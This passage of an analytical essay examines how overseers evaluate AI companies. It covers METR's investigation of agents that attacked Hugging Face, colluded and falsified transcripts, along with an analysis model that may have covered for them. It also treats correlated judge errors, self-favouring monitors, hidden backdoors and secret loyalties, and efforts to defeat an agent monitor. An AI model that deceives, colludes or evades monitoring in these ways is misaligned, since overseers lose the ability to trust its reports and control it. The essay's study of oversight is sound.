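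METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They had agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged between the agents. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the team's questions at some length. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

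OpenAI also had a say in what the investigators published. They could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators added that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is valuable because readers would otherwise have no idea how much was missing, but readers still have to take the investigators' word for it.

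OpenAI initially supplied an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. (OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six.) The sample exposed a gap in the evidence the trustee had selected, but only the trustee could fill it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, which the investigators think covers well over 95% of the relevant messages.

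The team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. Copies of Sol, often directing many other copies, searched the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages about them. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but short passages made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to defer to Sol.

Wijk and colleagues list this as a limitation for three reasons. One is that Sol made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

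Sol's bias may also have affected the investigators' impressions. In its reports, Sol often sided with whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious act a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that Sol's account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved it.

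The last reason is that the investigators could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators could not query, but about 5% were copies of Sol. In the largest set of transcripts, 122 of 1,196 were Sol's own. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognised as out of bounds, and was now helping to report on it. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

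In its defence, the team says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The amount of material supports this, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If the average were five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 160 working years to read all 1,300.

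Relying on Sol weakens some findings much more than others. When Sol reports that an agent agreed to join the attack, it can cite the passage for a person to check, but there is no passage to check when it reports finding no sign of something. For example, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they saw were obvious, and they found no subtler falsification when they looked for it. The 96 cases are fairly solid, but any conclusion that there were no subtle ones depends heavily on how well Sol searched, and its scan had missed at least one agent whose falsification the team already knew about.

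The report still embarrassed OpenAI, so neither the company's model nor its right to redact prevented damaging conclusions. But an overseer who relies on a trustee's AI faces several risks. The AI may make ordinary mistakes or favour systems that resemble it. The trustee may have tampered with it or may stop supplying it. A remedy for one problem can be almost useless against another.

### How much a second reviewer adds

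The usual remedy for ordinary mistakes is a second opinion. How much it adds depends on how strongly the two reviewers' errors are correlated. The share of problems that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always err on the same cases. The table applies the formula to two reviewers who each miss 10% of the problems in a set of logs.

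| Correlation between errors | Problems that both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In logs with 1,000 problems, a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' misses leaves 55 problems that neither reviewer finds. An overseer who assumed the misses were independent would expect only 10.

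Measured correlations between the best models' errors are about this high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with a trusted answer key. On one set of 400 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

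Part of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key, because every good judge will appear to make the same mistake wherever the key is wrong. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong, two judges who made unrelated errors on another 4% of questions would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key made little difference for a group of weaker judges, but frontier models make so few mistakes that a few bad labels could matter much more. The true correlation might be well below 0.56, though probably not zero.

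Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth slightly less than two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous they were still wrong about 9% of the time, and the best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better. People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

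A model from another company is probably a better second reviewer than another copy of the trustee's, but the advantage may be small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems, those correlations imply that 5.8% of problems would get past both reviewers if they came from the same family, and 4.1% if they came from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different frontier companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

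The problem may be worse for forecasts, which an overseer needs to judge how a system will behave in new conditions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models. Some may have been trained on the answers to some of the questions, but leaving out the suspect questions hardly changed the result. If three AI systems all predict that a model will be safe, the overseer has learned little more than if she had asked one.

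### Models that favour similar models

Correlated errors also distort a model's evaluations of other models. A model used as a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. So a trustee's newest model would tend to overrate the trustee's older models.

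Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark answers to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

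The same study compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. This is a problem for overseers, who will depend more on AI reviewers as systems become harder for people to check. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, which are unlike an investigation of an agent's conduct. Nobody has yet shown that two models searching real logs would overlook the same misconduct.

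Judges also favour their own answers, though this is easy to mismeasure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model might rate its own answers highly because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest.

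Hiding the names of the models, which might seem the obvious precaution, was not enough. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly instead of rising. The models may simply prefer the content or style that they tend to produce. (The comparison was with other AI judges and not with doctors, so it shows that a model is kinder to its own answer than its rivals are, but not which of them is right.)

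An overseer can reduce the bias through how she presents actions and what she asks about them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied AI monitors that review actions by coding and other agents. A monitor was more likely to overlook a risky or incorrect action when the conversation presented it as something the monitor had just done. Merely telling the monitor that the same model had produced the action did not have this effect. The overseer should therefore give the monitor each action in a fresh conversation, as a document to review. It may also help to ask the trustee's model narrow questions, such as "Did the agent open this file?" rather than "Did the agent behave reasonably?" *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer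 followed its instructions.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which governments might use, has the same problem. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the true share is lower. The rise is more reliable than either number, as long as Anthropic used the same rater throughout, because a constant bias would affect both figures. Outsiders could test the index by having people or another company's model rate a random sample of the same work, but they would need Anthropic's internal records.

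### Hidden flaws and secret loyalties

Everything so far assumes that the trustee supplied an honest tool. A trustee could instead train a model that reviews other companies accurately but overlooks certain faults in the trustee's own systems. This would be a secret loyalty. A few employees, or an intruder who got into the training process, might create one without the knowledge of the company's leaders.

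Testing may not reveal a flaw that the trustee has deliberately hidden in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with a hidden flaw that only a secret signal activates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who can only give the classifier inputs and see its outputs cannot practically distinguish it from an honestly trained one. For some kinds of model, the trainer can hide the flaw even from an auditor who can read the weights.

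The theorem describes what a skilled trainer could do and is no evidence that any AI company has done it. Its result for auditors who can read the weights also covers only particular training methods. But the theorem does rule out the reassuring argument that enough tests would have found any hidden flaw. Random tests are no more likely to hit a rare signal than to find a rare flawed step in a record.

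The overseer is in a somewhat better position when the suspect model is her own audit tool. A loyalty that protects the trustee has to operate when the tool reads the trustee's files, so she can plant faults in the trustee's real files and see whether the tool reports them. If it finds such faults in other companies' files but not in the trustee's, she has good reason to be suspicious. This test fails if the loyalty depends on a signal that the trustee adds only to the files it wants to protect. To guard against this, she should rewrite or summarise the files with a different tool before the audit, which might remove the signal but might also remove evidence.

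A model could also mislead her even if nobody trained it to. Wijk and colleagues worried about this with Sol. Ordinary accuracy tests offer little protection, since a model might answer those honestly and still cover for other agents in a real investigation.

### When the trustee controls the supply

Even an accurate and honest tool can be unavailable when an overseer needs it. Safety filters meant to stop people from using Sol for hacking at first hindered the investigation at OpenAI, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI gave the team a version without those filters, which the investigators call crucial. It also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A search that took one day at the higher limit would have taken ten at the original one, and the team had only six days on site.

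OpenAI was generous here, but it could have refused any of these requests without breaking a rule. It could also have refused indirectly, by retiring the model, raising its price, or suspending outside access for a month during a security review. None of these would look like obstruction, and some might be justified. After the incident, OpenAI blocked access to the research model behind most of the attack, even for its own researchers. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the outside team could only read what the model had done, not run experiments on it.

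Dependence can affect an overseer even if the trustee never withdraws anything. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. While drafting, they knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. To their credit, they admit that this influenced some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but if it still needed the company's model to read them, some of the pressure would remain.

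### What an independent tool can check

Computer scientists met an older version of this problem with compilers, the programs that turn the code people write into instructions a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a way past the password check when it compiles a login program. It also copies this sabotage into each new version of itself that it compiles. Someone could then delete the sabotage from the compiler's source code, and an inspector who read that code would find nothing wrong, even though each new version would still contain the sabotage.

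AI developers already use their current models to help train and test the next ones. A hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next, much as a sabotaged compiler can insert the same sabotage into its successor. If that happened, an overseer who used the old model to audit the new one would be relying on a compromised auditor.

David A. Wheeler developed a way to check a compiler for sabotage. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. This produces a new copy of the suspect compiler, which she uses to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been sabotaged, and always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect's own compiled program bit for bit. If the two differ, something is wrong. The second compiler can be slow and out of date, as long as it is free of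 the sabotage that would make the two programs match.

Wheeler's method cannot establish whether an AI model has been corrupted, because two uncorrupted models often give different answers. If the trustee's model detects no misconduct and a rival's model detects some, one of them may be biased or simply wrong. An overseer also usually cannot rebuild the trustee's model from its training data and compare the results. She would rarely have the data or the money, and small differences in hardware and timing can produce different weights. She can still use Wheeler's main idea, that a saboteur who has corrupted one tool will have a hard time corrupting an unrelated one to match.

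A competitor's model protects the overseer better against tampering than against ordinary error. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may well overlook the same subtle fault, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to give Claude a secret loyalty to OpenAI. The rival may be biased against the trustee, since it gains if a competitor looks bad, so the overseer should ask the rival's model for evidence she can check. The trustee will also object, with some reason, to her sending its confidential logs to a competitor.

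An overseer can run an open-weight model on her own machines, which keeps her material confidential, and nobody can withdraw the model. It will usually be some months behind the best closed models, but a weaker reviewer can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and five small open-weight ones, although the frontier judges were wrong about 11% of the time and the open-weight ones about 34%.

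By a rough calculation from these averages, two frontier judges from different companies, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the six that Hossain and colleagues tested, would both be wrong on about 5.3% of questions. A frontier judge and an open one would both be wrong on about 4.8%, so the weaker second judge exposes slightly more of the first one's mistakes. But it also creates much more work, because someone has to settle each disagreement, and the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of questions, compared with about 11% for the two frontier judges.

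This advantage might shrink. The open models in that comparison were small and fairly old, and the evidence from Goel and Kim suggests that better ones would make more of the same mistakes as frontier models. An open model trained on a trustee's outputs could also inherit the trustee's blind spots. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't prove that its developer hid nothing in them.

*Publicly run models.* A government or a group of universities could train a model for oversight and publish its data and methods. Swiss public institutions did something like this in 2025 with Apertus, a language model whose training data and code are open to inspection. An overseer would then know far more about where her tool came from, and no company could cut her off. But public models are built on much smaller budgets than commercial ones, so they lag further behind. Their developers also answer to the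 government that funds them, which is a drawback when the trustee is a public agency.

An overseer needs some cases in which she already knows the truth, whichever tools she chooses. She can plant faults in a set of logs and count how many each tool finds. If two tools each miss 20 out of 200 faults, and 11 of those misses are shared, each tool has an error rate of 10% and the correlation between their errors is about 0.5. If their errors were unrelated, she would expect only two shared misses. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to check for shared mistakes before relying on a panel's votes.

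Without planted cases, the overseer can easily underestimate how many faults remain undiscovered. A common way to estimate this number is to see how far two reviewers' findings overlap. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 faults and each reviewer finds 900. If their errors are uncorrelated, both reviewers find 810 of the same faults, and together they find 990. The standard estimate of the total is 900 × 900 / 810, or 1,000, so the overseer correctly concludes that 10 are left. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both find 855 of the same faults, and together they find 945. The estimated total falls to about 947, so she concludes that only two faults are left, when there are 55.

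Planted cases have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when the worst faults are of a kind nobody has seen before. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. An overseer can improve her cases by taking them from incidents that investigators have confirmed and keeping them secret from the trustee, which might otherwise train its models on them.

A developer can also give up control of the software used to test its models. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free program for auditing AI models, and later passed it to Meridian Labs, a separate organisation. Petri uses one model to simulate the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and another to score the resulting conversations. After the transfer, Anthropic could no longer decide by itself which tests to add or how to score them, and rival companies had less reason to suspect that the program favoured Anthropic's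 model, Claude.

But Petri still needs one model to conduct the conversations and another to score them. If an overseer uses Claude for both jobs while auditing Claude, she brings back most of the dependence that the transfer removed. She could use a rival's model or an open one for the scoring, then have people read a random sample of the conversations it passed as well as those it flagged. If the scoring model is too lenient, its most harmful mistakes will be among the conversations it passed, which an overseer short of time is likely to skip.

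## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish

According to the third view, access to records settles whether AI dissolves or deepens the expertise monopoly, because an overseer with an excellent, independent AI tool still has nothing to analyse if the trustee withholds the records. Evidence is also of little use to a legislature or the public if the evaluator who finds it may not publish it. People who hold this view judge an outside evaluation by who chose and funded the evaluator, how much she could see, and who could stop her from publishing.

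Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs that they deceive their developers, takes this position in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. A better analyst might devise tests that models don't recognise as tests, but she couldn't learn from the final model alone what happened in training or whether the monitors work.

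Simple arithmetic shows what the view assumes. Suppose a serious flaw has left evidence in one place in the trustee's records. The chance that the public hears about it is

a × s × p

where a is the share of the records that the evaluator can see, s is the chance that she recognises the evidence if she sees it, and p is the chance that she can publish it. If these are 20%, 50% and 80% (invented figures), the public hears about the flaw 8% of the time. Perfect skill would raise this to 16%, and full access would raise it to 40%. But a team that can see everything and recognises only 5% of flaws needs better analysts. The third view is therefore strongest when access is scarcer than skill, and this can change quickly. Once the investigators at OpenAI had some 1,300 transcripts, their main difficulty was reading them.

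### What each kind of access can establish

An evaluator who can only query a model sees what it does in the situations she thinks to test. If it writes a working cyberattack, she knows that it can, but if it doesn't, it may be unable to, or it may be refusing or hiding the ability. Developers can make queries more informative by removing a model's safeguards and showing evaluators its reasoning, as OpenAI did when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

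Even so, the conclusions are limited. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and tested the model on five tasks. METR said it was collecting evidence about the model's ability to do AI research. It did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or to assess whether the model was aligned (pursuing the aims its developers intended).

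With access to a model's internals, an evaluator can look for signs that it treats a test differently from real use, even when its answers look the same. The tools are still immature, so her findings will more often justify further investigation than a conclusion. Training data and logs show what training rewarded and what the model has done. Staff can explain the records and mention ones she didn't know existed. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

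Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert human control, each of which requires different evidence.

| Claim | What an evaluator would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, the rewards given, and versions of the model saved during training |
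| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Freedom to design tests and to query the model without its safeguards |
| The model never attempted subversion inside the company | Complete logs of internal use |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | The model's raw reasoning and the monitoring system |

Testing the finished model helps mainly with the second row. Random checks cannot settle the claim in the third row, because they could miss a single incident that would disprove it. If an agreement covers one model's logs for three months, the evaluator can confirm the claim only for that model and those months.

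*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can know how much evidence an evaluation was based on. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

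Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An overseer who suspects a company of elaborate deception therefore cannot settle her doubts by ordering an audit, even a very good one. The levels would still be useful, because companies can describe anything from a fortnight of queries to several months in their offices as an "independent assessment". (Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in there being more audits.)

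### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators at his company "employee-like access". Reuters reported Anthropic's terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but have similar rights to publish.

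On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses the models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines Apollo's terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details from TechCrunch. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of all four.

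| Evaluator | Access | Limits and exclusions | Redaction and publication | Payment and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow investigations only | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | One review, after which Anthropic will consider widening access |
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly | METR accepts no payment |
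| METR at OpenAI | Saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement | May publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR accepts no payment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, datasets, training results and intermediate versions of models | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Six staff for four months |
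| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more access and approves Transluce's staff | OpenAI may request redactions; no public results about internal-only models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs; six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish what it learns as the work proceeds | – |

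METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to an employee's, but it excludes customer data, which limits what METR can find out about how Claude behaves when customers use it.

OpenAI's agreements are further from what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. According to Von Arx, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. thezvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

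Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish its results. This restriction is particularly important because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can use them to question executives. A legislature won't see them unless someone on the committee or in the company decides to share them.

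The embedded programmes have produced few findings so far. METR's publications list, *Updates*, had no entry up to 5 November that METR described as a product of its embedded work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo will struggle to assess most of its four claims.

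Narrow access can still be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. They had a well-defined target and could tell when they had succeeded, but it is much harder to show in three weeks that no such weakness exists.

### The right to say what is missing

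Publication has been harder to agree on than access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access. OpenAI had published its own principles in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for a company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but the time needs a limit, or a company could delay the report by making repairs slowly.

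A developer's veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. For example, 30 of 100 evaluations might find a serious problem. If the developer allows publication of only 9 of those 30 reports but 63 of the other 70, then 12.5% of the 72 published reports describe a serious problem, compared with 30% of all the evaluations.

In this example, silence is strong evidence of trouble, but only for people who know that an evaluation took place. Requiring every evaluator to announce their work at the start, with its scope and a publication date, would therefore be useful even if the developer kept its veto. Apollo calls the right to publicly explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to its agreement. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

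METR's publishing terms have improved during 2026. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5. By November, METR could state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

That right mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the study used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was much of the reason. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the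 evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the study was separate from the embedded programme, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are plausible, and because the same redaction can protect both the public and the company's commercial interests, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more without reading the deleted passages.

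Deeper access may make this conflict worse, because when an evaluator has better evidence, readers may have to take more of her report on trust. Earlier in the year, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, apart from cases it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. When it examined how Anthropic does its research, far more of the important evidence was secret. Zero-knowledge proofs can't generally remove this conflict when compliance depends on an expert's judgement. But a company can show the full report to a regulator who must keep it confidential, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases.

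Evaluators also need information from staff, and this led to another dispute at OpenAI. The company dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. The former employees have criticised the embedded programme. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his final week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Another, Tomek Korbak, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

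These accounts could both be true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that his employer is going back on its word. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors. Apollo's terms already require it to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who approaches it without authorisation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It is allowed to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

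### Can an invited reviewer disagree?

There is good evidence that an invited reviewer can publicly disagree with the company that invited it. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued in a published risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It gave METR additional private material and asked it to review the report. In May, METR replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

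Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing made the answers hard to interpret. It also said that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, reached a similar verdict.

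METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR examined Anthropic's reasons, found some of them bad, and used other evidence to reach its conclusion, which is what a novice in the position Goldman describes needs from a second expert.

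The disagreement did Anthropic little harm, since METR did not say that the model was too dangerous to use. A harder case came in November with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from the review, but the criticism still appeared. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator said that a company should withdraw its most profitable model.

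### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies provide access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much donor money has less to lose by displeasing a developer than one that depends on fees. But donations cannot replace access to a company's models, and the company can still decline to invite METR back.

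Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a damaging evaluation could hurt its sales. Faculty's engineers may still do honest work, but an overseer should want a second opinion from someone without that financial interest.

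Accounting shows the risk of companies paying their own evaluators. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. Congress then restricted the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

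Goodfire is also in an awkward position, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might receive another offer, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Critics can have interests too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) attacks OpenAI's power to set different terms for each assessor, and discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers can easily check the article's complaint about the terms against what the assessors published.

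Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The payment reform is probably the most important of these proposals and the least developed.

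### What the law can compel

All the arrangements so far depend on a developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no embedded evaluator has. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require technical access that may include source code. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

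Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements, these powers would weaken the monopoly, because the Commission chooses its own experts. METR's place at Anthropic leaves evaluation to the trustee and the evaluators it has chosen, however independent METR's judgement is. But the Act covers models that a company places on the European market, so it gives the Commission much less power over a model that a company uses only internally. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so the public may learn no more from a compulsory inspection than from a voluntary one.

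American federal policy relies more on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. A company can therefore control an audit's scope, staff and access, then cite that audit as evidence that it is keeping its promise.

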